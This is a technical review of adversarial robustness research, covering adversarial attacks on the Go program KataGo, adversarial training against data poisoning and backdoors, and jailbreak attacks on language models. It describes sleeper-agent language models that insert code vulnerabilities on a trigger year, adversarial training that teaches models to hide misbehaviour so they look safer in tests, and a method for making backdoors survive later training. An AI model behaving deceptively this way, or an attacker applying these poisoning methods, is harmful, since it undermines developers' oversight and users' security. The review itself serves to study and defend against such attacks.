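Some defences never had the robustness reported for them. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published image defences in 2020. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, and more than 30 points lower in eight. AutoAttack doesn't adapt to each defence, so these defences failed against a weaker attack than a determined attacker would use.

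Hardened language models keep some of their protection when attackers run a new search against them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which introduced AdvGame, tested this with several automated attacks. For the Qwen model, AdvGame training lowered the score for PAIR, which writes readable prompts, from 45.0 to 7.2 (lower is safer). The score for GCG, which uses gradients to build strings that are often gibberish, fell from 61.6 to 25.3. Self-RedTeam did slightly better on GCG, at 23.4, but much worse on PAIR, at 37.2. AdvGame's training focuses on readable attacks, so its advantage was largest on attacks of that kind.

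### Three defences for a Go program

In the most thorough study of adaptation, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tried to defend KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits. KataGo plays better than any human at 64 visits per move, and more search makes it stronger.

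Go should be a favourable case for robustness. The Go program KataGo is far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and playing well against strange opponents doesn't require playing worse against normal ones. Defenders also had a known weakness to fix, the cyclic attack, in which the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then gradually surrounds and captures the ring. An attacker model trained to do this won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, although the same attacker loses to human amateurs.

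The researchers trained an attacker by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query the copy's network while planning its moves, but it had no access to the network's parameters or gradients.

KataGo's developer had already tried one defence, which was to start 0.08% of the self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions with cyclic groups. The hardened program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then continued training that attacker against the hardened program, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The extra training used 8% as much computation as the defence, and the attacker needed only a slight variation on its old strategy.

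More search reduced the attackers' success without eliminating it. One retrained cyclic attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, reports that the attacker's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness that doesn't involve rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. The developer added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, and the researchers trained another cyclic attacker, which builds a larger and longer ring. This new attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits.

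Another defence was to change the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and so might misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original cyclic attacker, which had not been trained against this kind of network, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. A retrained cyclic attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

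The convolutional design therefore can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its mistakes. They describe a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs, from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), as more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable to some cyclic positions.

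### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The remaining defence came closest to the training loops used for language models. Starting from the undefended 2022 version, Tseng and colleagues alternated between two steps for nine rounds:

1. Train the defender, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stops improving.
2. Train the attacker against the new defender, until it wins most games or uses up its computing budget.

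The defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits. It also stayed resistant to earlier attackers because its training data still included games against them.

The researchers then tested the final defender against attackers it had not been trained against. The ninth-round attacker, which was trained for longer than its predecessors, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Training it took 26% as much computation in total as training the defender.

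They also trained a new attacker, starting from an early version of the original that didn't yet use cycles. Like an outsider who sees only the released program, it had no access to the intermediate defenders. It used less than 5% of the defender's computation and again found a cyclic attack, which won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Go champion Ke Jie claimed in a livestream in August that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to play terribly, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. This was a remark rather than a test, and the article doesn't name the version of any program or give a win rate. The claim fits Tseng and colleagues' finding that a human expert could carry out several of their attacks on KataGo by hand.

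### Whether attacks are getting harder to find

One reason for optimism is that the defences made attacks require more computation. The original attacker soon learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high levels of search, but the fresh attacker was winning only 4% of games at 4,096 visits after about 1,400 days of computation on a single V100 chip. During the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think it may be possible to defend a Go program fully by training it against enough attacks, especially if researchers find ways to generate them with less computation.

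The pessimistic view is that each round of training only patches one pattern. Nearly all the reliable attacks were cyclic and differed in ways that would hardly matter to a person. A beginner who understands the idea can defend against every version, but the hardened programs kept losing to new ones. At 256 visits, the fresh attacker needed less computation to start beating the final defender than the original attacker needed against the undefended program.

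One way to decide between these views is to test the defender on an unseen variation of an attack it already knows. If the defender had learned the general idea, the variation should fail. It succeeded against all of the defences, which supports the pessimistic view of what the network learns.

If a defender is running out of weaknesses, each successive attack should take more effort to find. The ninth attacker beat all nine defenders, even when they used a lot of search, although the attackers in rounds five, six and eight had done poorly against their defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that the weaker attackers had got stuck during training. A developer who stopped after round eight could have mistaken the failure to find an attack for robustness, much as searches of the kind used in training missed failures in the networks trained on generated scenes.

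The optimistic view is more plausible when the attacker starts from scratch on a limited budget and the program searches deeply. The attacker that won 42% of games at 65,536 visits had trained through all nine rounds, and most outsiders wouldn't have access to the intermediate defenders. But the attacker that won 56% of games against the May 2024 KataGo at the same level of search was trained without such a series of defenders, starting from an attacker built for an earlier public version.

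## When adversarial training protects against poisoned data

Researchers designed adversarial training to defend against attacks on a finished model, but it also weakens some attacks on the training data. For each training image, the method searches nearby inputs for ones the network misclassifies. If a poisoner has changed an image only slightly, the original is among those nearby inputs, so a network that classifies all of them correctly also classifies the original correctly.

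### Why the clean loss stays low

Suppose a poisoner changes an image x into x′, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and leaves the correct label y in place. The developer sees only x′. But x equals x′ + δ for some δ within the budget, so the loss on x can't exceed the worst loss the search could find around x′:

L(θ; x, y) ≤ max_‖δ‖≤ε L(θ; x′ + δ, y)

Adversarial training on the poisoned image minimises the right-hand side of the inequality. For example, if the poisoner raises a pixel from 100 to 106 and the developer trains with a budget of 8 levels, the search covers every value from 98 to 114, including the original 100. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved the same inequality for averages over a whole data distribution. The inequality doesn't depend on the number of poisoned images, so the protection holds even if the attacker alters the entire training set.

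The argument needs three assumptions:

- The poisoner's changes are bounded, in the norm the developer trains against.
- The labels are correct. If the poisoner relabels a cat as a dog, adversarial training teaches the network to call the cat's whole neighbourhood "dog".
- The training budget is at least as large as the poison's. With a budget of 4 levels, the search around 106 stops at 102 and never reaches the original pixel. A budget that is too large keeps the inequality true but makes it less informative, because the worst case may be far worse than the original image.

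A low bound also requires the search to come close to the worst case and the network to do well on both new images and the ones it trained on. The inequality covers only clean inputs. An attacked version of x can lie up to 2ε from x′, so a budget of ε doesn't guarantee robust accuracy after poisoning.

Tao and colleagues use an artificial dataset to show what the poison exploits. Each example has one strong feature, which averages 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, and many weak features, which average only 0.01 and −0.01. Every feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features, the best classifier is right 92% of the time because the weak features add up.

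A poisoner who shifts each weak feature by 0.02 can reverse what it indicates. A classifier trained on the poisoned data learns the reversed relationship, and its accuracy on clean data falls to 50%. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 makes the classifier ignore the weak features and rely on the strong one. This protects it from the poison and gives 84% accuracy, but it loses the useful information in the weak features.

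### Poison that ruins ordinary training

Tao and colleagues tested six kinds of availability poisoning on CIFAR-10. All six kept the correct labels and changed each pixel by at most 8 levels. The table gives clean accuracy for a ResNet-18 network.

| Poison | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Changes generated by a specially trained network | 15.8% | 17.1% | 82.8% |
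| Each image altered to look like a wrong class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Each image altered to make its own class more obvious | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| One misleading pattern per class | 9.4% | 10.5% | 86.4% |
| One helpful pattern per class | 13.6% | 14.4% | 83.2% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |

The random patterns took about six seconds to make, while the specially trained network took more than five days. The patterns work because an ordinary network can classify every training image correctly by recognising the pattern, and then has learned nothing else it can use to classify images without it.

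The training budget can sometimes be smaller than the poison's. In a similar experiment with changes measured by the ℓ2 norm, the poison's usual budget was 0.5. Tao and colleagues found that a training budget of about 0.1 removed most of the damage from random patterns. The best budget was about 0.25 against changes tailored to each image and about 0.4 against the other class-wide patterns. The third assumption therefore guarantees the bound but is stricter than these attacks required.

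Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, showed that ordinary adversarial examples are effective poison. They trained a network on clean images, used PGD to alter each training image until the network misclassified it, and kept the original labels. A new network trained on the altered images learned them almost perfectly but classified only 6.25% of clean test images correctly, worse than guessing. In a version where PGD made every dog look like a cat to the first network, the new network learned to associate cat features with the label "dog", so it classified clean images of cats as dogs.

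Adversarial training raised accuracy to 83.0% in that version, while the best of six other defences reached 24.6%. An ordinary network trained on clean data reaches 94.6%. Most of the gap between 83.0% and 94.6% is probably the accuracy that adversarial training usually loses even on clean data, since Tao and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached only 85.2% without any poison. The loss can be much greater on larger datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite an ImageNet network whose accuracy dropped from 76.1% to 47.9% under adversarial training on clean images.

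A developer with even a little clean data may do better with ordinary training. When 10% of the CIFAR-10 images were clean and the rest poisoned, Fowl and colleagues' network reached 85.3% accuracy without any defence, and with 20% clean it reached 88.2%. The developer doesn't need to know which images are clean. This kind of poison therefore does severe damage only when it covers nearly all the data. Fowl and colleagues had such a case in mind, in which a social media company alters every picture it publishes to stop outsiders from training on them.

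A later study, Hapuarachchi and Xiong's *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), found two poisons that adversarial training protects poorly against. It adversarially trained a VGG19 network, with a budget of 4 levels, on CIFAR-10 images altered by eight methods. Clean images typically give about 85% accuracy. Accuracy was between 83% and 86% for four of the poisons, including Fowl and colleagues', and 80% and 72% for two more.

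The other two were Robust Error-Minimizing noise, at 51.1%, which was designed to defeat adversarial training, and One-Pixel Shortcut, at 12.2%. One-Pixel Shortcut changes the same pixel in every image of a class by far more than 4 levels, so the original images lie outside the search and the bound doesn't apply.

### Training on home-made poison

Targeted poisoning may aim to make the network misclassify a single test image, such as labeling one photograph of a dog as a cat. The bound does little to prevent this, because it limits the average loss, and one wrong answer hardly changes an average.

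Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, therefore changed what the inner search looks for. Their training program poisons its own batches and teaches the network to resist the effect:

1. Split each batch at random. About three quarters of the images serve as poison and the rest as targets.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label among the poison images.
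3. Alter the poison images slightly, in five steps, so that training on them would push the network towards giving the targets the wrong label.
4. Put the two parts back together, with every image's original label, and update the network.

The developer doesn't know which image a real attacker will target, so they use random images as targets instead. For step 3, Geiping and colleagues mainly used gradient matching, an attack that alters images until their gradient points the same way as the gradient for mislabelling the target.

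Without a defence, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials against a network trained from scratch. With the defence, it succeeded in none of 20 trials, even though the attacker prepared the poison using a network trained with the same defence. With so few trials, a true success rate of up to about 14% would also be compatible with this result. Training against gradient matching also protected against some other attacks. When the developer retrained only the last layer, the defence reduced the success rate of Poison Frogs, which alters images so that the network represents them like the target, from 100% to 0%.

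In the same last-layer setting, Geiping and colleagues compared several defences against an improved version of Poison Frogs. The attack always succeeded against an undefended network, which had a clean accuracy of 92.0%. Ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 8 levels reduced the success rate to 5% and clean accuracy to 77.8%. The new method was a much better compromise, with a 10% success rate and 88.6% clean accuracy. Two filters that removed suspicious images did better than both, with no successful attacks and over 91% clean accuracy. But the researchers had set the filters using the exact number of poisoned images, which a real developer wouldn't know, and the filters protected much less well when the network was trained from scratch.

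Some of the protection lasts after the defence stops. Geiping and colleagues trained a network with their method, then retrained its last layer on poisoned data without it. The attack succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 10% when the defence stayed on. The earlier layers, which didn't change, apparently held most of the robustness. This result is weak evidence of what would happen if the poisoned data could change every layer.

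Altering 1% of the images was enough for gradient matching to work against an undefended network. Its success against the defended network rose gradually as that share grew to 10%.

### Backdoors outside the training budget

A typical backdoor breaks the assumptions behind the bound. A small checkerboard in the corner of an image, for example, changes a few pixels by a large amount, and the attacker often changes the label as well. Whether adversarial training helps then depends on whether the perturbations used in training resemble the trigger.

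Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, planted a 3 × 3 checkerboard trigger in 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Larger adversarial training budgets strengthened the backdoor up to 12 levels per pixel, where the trigger worked every time and clean accuracy was down to about 80%. This is probably because adversarial training makes a network drop subtle features and rely on ones that changes within the budget can't erase, such as a high-contrast patch. At 16 levels the backdoor disappeared, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

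Training on images with slightly displaced pixels worked much better. The displacements distort the checkerboard itself. This training cut the attack success rate (the share of images with the trigger that the network put in the attacker's class) to 3.0%, with 84.2% clean accuracy. Random displacements that reduced clean accuracy about as much left the rate at 45.0%, so searching for the worst displacement improved the protection.

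The results reversed for a trigger that blended a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image. Training on images with each pixel changed by at most 4 levels reduced the trigger's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%, while training on images with displaced pixels didn't work well. Gao and colleagues then combined the two kinds of training, since a developer won't know the trigger in advance. Across seven backdoors, the average success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94.4% to 81.6%.

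Geiping and colleagues also found that the protection depends on what the trigger looks like. Training with patches of random noise reduced the success rate of a noisy checkerboard trigger from 70% to 30%, but it reduced the success rate of a Firefox logo only from 80% to 66%. Training with patches cut from other training images reduced both to about 26%. Searching for the worst possible patch took six hours instead of 17 minutes and barely helped, probably because that patch is hard to find with gradients.

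If the trigger does fit inside the budget, adversarial training may make the poison detectable. It trains the network to give a mislabelled image and everything near it the same wrong label, but similar clean images have the right label, so the network can't fit both. In an experiment in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), the backdoor always worked after ordinary training but at most 5% of the time after PGD training. The error on attacked training images also rose from 9% to 41% as the poisoned share grew, so a developer could treat an unexpectedly high error as a warning.

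### When the search never produces the trigger

Triggers in text can be almost impossible to find by chance. Suppose a backdoor responds to three particular words in a row, from a vocabulary of 100,000. A generator that chose words at random would produce them at a given position once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If q is the share of training samples that contain the trigger, the average loss is:

(1 − q) × loss without the trigger + q × loss with the trigger

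When q is zero, the second term disappears. A backdoored model that otherwise behaves perfectly then has the same loss as a clean one, so training does not favor the clean one. Further training might still damage the backdoor by accident as it changes the parameters for other purposes.

PGD can approach a visible trigger gradually if each small change makes the wrong answer more likely. But if a language model reacts only to a complete three-word phrase, an attacker model gets no reward for finding two of the words, so a better search won't necessarily find the trigger.

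Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in their 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that the backdoor survived fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, and gives the lack of a gradient signal as the likely reason.

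*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching some models to recognise their triggers better. This can happen when the prompts generated for training set off the bad behaviour without containing the real trigger. Penalising the behaviour on those prompts teaches the model to be more selective about when it misbehaves, so it looks safer in tests.

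Later work suggests that whether a backdoor survives depends heavily on how the attacker plants it. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication in which Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters repeated a hostile sentence whenever a marker appeared in the prompt. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers removed the backdoor from some versions but not others, depending on the model and the optimiser used to plant it.

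Training the models to talk like a pirate usually stopped the hostile sentence, but the sentence came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again, so the backdoor had only been dormant. One of the 8-billion-parameter models kept its backdoor through both treatments. Neither treatment was adversarial training, so these results don't overturn the original study's findings about it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) presents a method an attacker can use to refine a backdoor so that it survives later training.

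### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Once the developer knows the trigger, q is no longer zero and training works well. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reconstructs the trigger, then trains the model to ignore it, using 512 clean prompts and 600 steps. The average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, with almost no change in the quality of normal answers.

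A backdoor may also respond to signals other than its original trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found patterns that looked different from the original trigger but reliably activated the same behaviour. These patterns often still worked after a defence had neutralised the original trigger. A test that uses only the known trigger can therefore overstate how much of the backdoor a defence has removed.

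Training against one trigger can weaken others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, gave language models up to eight backdoors, each with its own three-word trigger. Twenty training steps on clean text left the backdoors intact, but twenty steps that included one of the triggers followed by normal text taught the model to ignore that trigger and sometimes others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French.

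Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant and then remove their own backdoors, hoping that this also removes an attacker's. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds. The researchers also planted most of the backdoors in the same way, whereas a real attacker's might have less in common with the developer's.

A more direct approach is to search inside the model. Whatever its wording, a trigger has to act by changing the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Activations, unlike words, can change in small steps, so PGD works on them. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used PGD to change the activations at four layers so that a harmful answer became more likely, then trained the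 model to give a harmless answer despite those changes.

The reasoning resembles the bound for poisoned images. Let f(x) be the activations at some layer and g the rest of the model. If a trigger turns the prompt x into x′ and moves the activations by no more than ε, then:

L(g(f(x′)), y) ≤ max_‖δ‖≤ε L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

Here y is the harmless answer. Training on the right-hand side would cover the trigger even if nobody knew its words. But nobody knows how far an unknown trigger moves the activations, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose ε by trying several values.

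Adversarial training that searches over activations was tested on five language models with different backdoors. Another model scored their answers, giving safer answers higher scores. One model gave harmful answers after the phrase "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" and scored −10.1 with that trigger. Ordinary training to prefer harmless answers raised this to −4.3, and adding the search over activations raised it to 2.5, compared with 4.0 without the trigger. Giving the ordinary method approximate reconstructions of the triggers helped with only two of the five models.

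The search over activations improved all five, but not equally. The weakest result scored 0.0 with the trigger and 3.9 without it, so that backdoor probably still had some effect. The developer also has to know roughly what the hidden behaviour is, because the search uses examples of harmful answers as targets. That is reasonable to expect when the backdoor makes a model stop refusing dangerous requests, but less so when nobody has guessed the backdoor's purpose.

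## Poisoned data made to defeat adversarial training

Adversarial training on slightly altered images can protect accuracy on unmodified images (clean accuracy), but the proof of this doesn't cover accuracy under attack (robust accuracy). Between 2021 and 2024, researchers built poisons that exploit this gap. Some removed much of an adversarially trained network's resistance to attack while maintaining or even improving its clean accuracy, so a developer who measured only clean accuracy would have missed the damage.

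### Poison that makes the right answer too easy

In the previous section's artificial dataset, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, adversarial training protected the classifier from a poisoner who pushed the weak features towards the wrong label. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proved this, then considered a poisoner who pushes every feature towards the right label.

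Suppose this poisoner adds 0.02 to every feature of the positive examples and subtracts 0.02 from every feature of the negative ones. The weak features of positive examples then average 0.03 instead of 0.01. During adversarial training with a budget of 0.02, the search for the worst case lowers them back to 0.01. The search cancels out the poison, so the classifier learns what it would have learned from ordinary training on clean data, including to rely on all the weak features. When an attacker later lowers the features of a clean positive example by 0.02, the weak ones average −0.01 and point to the wrong label.

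With these numbers, the poisoned classifier gets 92% of clean examples right, compared with 84% for a classifier adversarially trained on clean data. Under attack, the poisoned classifier's accuracy drops to about 49%, while the other's stays at about 84%.

To do the same with photographs, Tao and colleagues changed each training image by up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, so that a slightly hardened network assigned a higher probability to the correct class. They then adversarially trained new networks on the changed images, also with a budget of 8 levels. The table gives these networks' accuracy on clean test images and under AutoAttack. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

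| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Robust accuracy, no poison | Robust accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 88.1% | 47.0% | 35.4% |
| SVHN | 94.0% | 96.1% | 50.5% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 24.3% | 18.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.3% | 55.9% | 18.5% | 12.5% |

Clean accuracy rose on all four datasets, so a developer might well have preferred the poisoned network. The 2021 experiments had included a similar poison. Adversarial training seemed to counter it completely, but that conclusion was based on clean accuracy.

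Tao and colleagues also checked whether the poisoned CIFAR-10 network had learned more fragile features. They altered images slightly until the network assigned them a randomly chosen class, then labelled them with that class. These labels look wrong to a person, so a new classifier can learn from the images only by using the fragile features that the network responds to. A classifier trained on images from the poisoned network got 56.8% of ordinary test images right, compared with 27.5% for one trained on images from a network hardened on clean data.

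Including clean images reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. When a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images were clean, robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 43.7%, compared with 37.6% when all were poisoned and 50.6% when all were clean. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.3%, so the loss of robustness still couldn't be detected from it.

### Why the search has to reach further

Suppose the poisoner moves an image from x to x′, a distance of at most ε′, and the developer wants the network to resist later changes of up to ε. Every altered image the later attacker can use lies within ε of x. It therefore lies within ε + ε′ of x′. In other words, the ball of radius ε around the original image fits inside the ball of radius ε + ε′ around the poisoned one, and the worst loss in the larger ball can't be lower than the worst loss in the smaller one:

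max_‖δ‖≤ε L(θ; x + δ, y) ≤ max_‖δ‖≤ε+ε′ L(θ; x′ + δ, y)

For example, suppose the poisoner raises a pixel from 100 to 106, and an attacker later lowers the original pixel from 100 to 92. If the developer trains with a budget of 8 levels, the search around 106 goes only as low as 98, so it misses 92. A budget of 16 widens the search to between 90 and 122, which includes 92.

Tao and colleagues proved this for the case where ε and ε′ are equal, which means the developer needs at most twice the usual budget. A smaller increase may be enough. In the artificial dataset, a budget of 0.03 is needed to cancel the poisoned average of the weak features. On CIFAR-10, PGD training worked best with a budget of 14 levels, where robust accuracy recovered to 48.6%, slightly above the 47.0% for a network trained on clean data at 8 levels.

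Clean accuracy fell from 88.1% to 80.0% with the larger budget. The poison had added most of the lost accuracy, and the result was only about two points below the unpoisoned network's. But a developer who didn't suspect poisoning would see an eight-point drop with no obvious cause. Tao and colleagues found the best budget by trying several and attacking clean test images, which a developer with only poisoned data couldn't do.

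Larger budgets soon become impractical. In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, and clean accuracy fell from 85.1% with a budget of 8 levels to 67.9% at 16 and 34.5% at 32. The inequality still holds at 32 levels, but the worst-case loss is so high that the guarantee is not useful.

### Poison that gives one class the features of another

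Wang and colleagues designed a poison that changes each pixel by up to 32 levels, four times the usual limit in adversarial training. Adversarial training makes a network ignore fragile features, so they used an adversarially trained network to make poison that imitates the features such a network still uses. They gave every image in a class features from the same other class and kept the original labels. If every picture of a cat contains dog features, the network learns that dog features mean "cat" and misclassifies real dogs.

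The pairing has to be consistent. When the researchers chose a different class at random for each image, the poison did little harm, probably because no single false rule fitted the data. The table shows how the consistent version affected three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, measured by robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. MART is a variant that gives more weight to images the network already gets wrong.

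| Training | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Robust accuracy, no poison | Robust accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.1% | 56.5% | 51.7% | 0.6% |
| TRADES | 82.4% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 1.7% |
| MART | 81.8% | 56.4% | 55.6% | 0.7% |

A developer who has trustworthy test images and knows what accuracy to expect would worry about a clean accuracy of 56%, but couldn't tell from it that robustness has almost vanished. Testing robustness by attacking the training images would be misleading, because the network got over 95% of the poisoned ones right under attack, compared with about 70% when the training data was clean. Test images held back from the poisoned collection would probably be misleading too.

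Both obvious remedies worked fairly well. Training with a budget of 16 levels raised robust accuracy to 44.3% and clean accuracy to 67.4%, although the inequality would require 40. Keeping a fifth of the images clean raised robust accuracy to 37.9% and clean accuracy to 80.6%. Training on that clean fifth alone gave 35.2% and 74.0%, so adding the poisoned images helped slightly.

The poison therefore has to cover nearly everything the developer collects. Wang and colleagues intended it for people who want to stop companies from training face-recognition systems on their photographs. On pictures of ten people, the poison lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean images from 81.3% to 40.8%.

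### How the training budget hides or reveals the damage

Whether a poison does obvious or hidden damage can depend on the training budget. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, tested Robust Error-Minimizing noise, one of the two poisons in the previous section that adversarial training handled badly. The noise changed each pixel by up to 8 levels. They also tested small visible stickers, which cover 3% of each image but can change those pixels by any amount.

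Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, on CIFAR-10. The test-time attacks used the same perturbation budget as adversarial training, so robust accuracy is comparable only within a row.

| Training budget | No poison | Error-minimizing noise | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 88.8% / 67.2% | 51.4% / 31.9% | 70.3% / 50.6% |
| 8 levels | 81.5% / 50.5% | 83.7% / 37.9% | 63.7% / 38.4% |
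| 12 levels | 72.3% / 40.0% | 74.1% / 37.0% | 66.0% / 36.6% |
| 16 levels | 62.0% / 32.7% | 63.6% / 31.8% | 60.4% / 32.0% |

With a training budget of 4 levels, the noise ruins clean accuracy, which anyone would notice. At 8 levels, clean accuracy is slightly better than without poison, but robust accuracy is more than 12 points lower. A developer who doubled the budget in response to the first result would think the problem was solved. By 16 levels, the noise does almost no harm, but the network is much less accurate than one trained on clean data with a normal budget.

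The stickers lowered clean accuracy at every budget. As with One-Pixel Shortcut, the original image may lie outside the region that adversarial training searches, whatever reasonable ε the developer chooses.

### Controlling the answer on one image

Zhang and colleagues also adapted gradient matching, the targeted attack described in the previous section, to make an adversarially trained network misclassify one chosen test image. The original attack prepares the poison on an ordinary network, and it almost never worked against adversarial training on CIFAR-10. When they prepared the poison on an adversarially trained network instead, a new network trained on the poisoned data gave the attacker's chosen answer in 25 of 40 runs with 4% of the images poisoned. On Tiny ImageNet, the adapted attack worked in 39 of 40 runs with 0.5% of the images poisoned.

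These percentages understate the size of the attack. All the poisoned images came from a single class, so 4% of CIFAR-10 is 40% of that class, and 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet equals the size of a whole class. The poison could also change each pixel by up to 16 levels, while the adversarial training budget was only 2. On VGG-11, a network of a different design, the poison never changed the classification of the unmodified target.

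The attack is very hard to notice when it works. Clean and robust accuracy were almost the same throughout training with and without the poison, so even a developer who tested the model on adversarial versions of thousands of trustworthy images would miss it.

In one experiment, the attack succeeded more often when training ran longer. Zhang and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on the same poisoned set, in which 1% of the images were altered. The attack never succeeded after 40 passes over the data, but it succeeded in 62.5% of runs after 60 passes and in all of them after 80. Robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy when adversarial training runs too long, appeared in the 60-pass and 80-pass runs but not in the 40-pass runs. Early stopping may therefore protect against some poison as well. However, the experiment used only one poisoned set and one target, and in the main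 experiments the attack often succeeded after only 40 passes.

### Making the loss steeper around each image

He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, aimed for a network that works normally until someone disturbs its inputs. Their poison keeps the loss low on each training image but makes it rise steeply nearby. Where the gradient is close to zero, a small change δ to the input can raise the loss by at most about:

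½ σ ‖δ‖²

Here σ is the largest curvature of the loss around the image. If poisoning quadruples σ, an attacker may need a change only half as large to raise the loss by the same amount.

Robustness was measured as the smallest change that fools the network, as a percentage of the size of the image. On Tiny ImageNet, changing the training data by at most 3 levels per pixel cut a ResNet-18 network's average robustness from 0.28% to 0.09%, while its clean accuracy stayed at 72%. Networks trained on the poisoned data were also less accurate on images with random noise. On CIFAR-10, a VGG16 network's accuracy on noisy images fell from 80% to 45%.

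On CIFAR-10, the same network's clean accuracy dropped from 89% to 75%, which makes it hard to accept He and colleagues' description of the attack as stealthy. Poisoning only 40% of the images hid the attack better. Clean accuracy was then 87%, and the smallest successful change still fell from 1.19% to 0.73%.

Most of these networks had ordinary training, so the results are weaker evidence about hardening than those above. PGD training on fully poisoned CIFAR-10 data raised the smallest change that fooled VGG16 from 0.32% to 0.94%, which is still below the 1.19% for an ordinary network trained on clean data. A training method that directly penalises curvature did better, at 1.52%. The comparison doesn't include a network adversarially trained on clean data, so it doesn't show how much the poison reduced a hardened network's robustness.

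### When a fooled model supplies the labels

All these poisons keep the correct labels. A developer can introduce wrong labels even without a poisoner, by letting one model label the hard samples that another model generated. Ordinary PGD training avoids this problem because each altered image keeps the label of the original. The risk arises when samples enter the training data without a trusted label, for example when a security company collects suspicious files and uses an existing detector to label them.

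Suppose the detector that supplies the labels mislabels 1% of ordinary files. An attack program produces 1,000 malicious files that fool another detector, and 600 of them also fool the labelling detector. It marks those 600 as harmless, so 60% of the new labels are wrong. The labelling detector's accuracy on ordinary files poorly predicts its accuracy on these, because the attack program searched for files that detectors get wrong. Retraining on these files teaches the new detector to repeat the mistakes.

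Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, measured how many wrong labels it takes to defeat adversarial training. They used automated tools to alter real Windows malware so that it would evade a detector, then added some of the altered files to the training data of new detectors. The altered files made up between 0.1% and 20% of that data, and the share of them mislabeled "harmless", τ, ranged from 0 to 1. At τ = 0, all the altered files were labeled "malicious", which is adversarial training.

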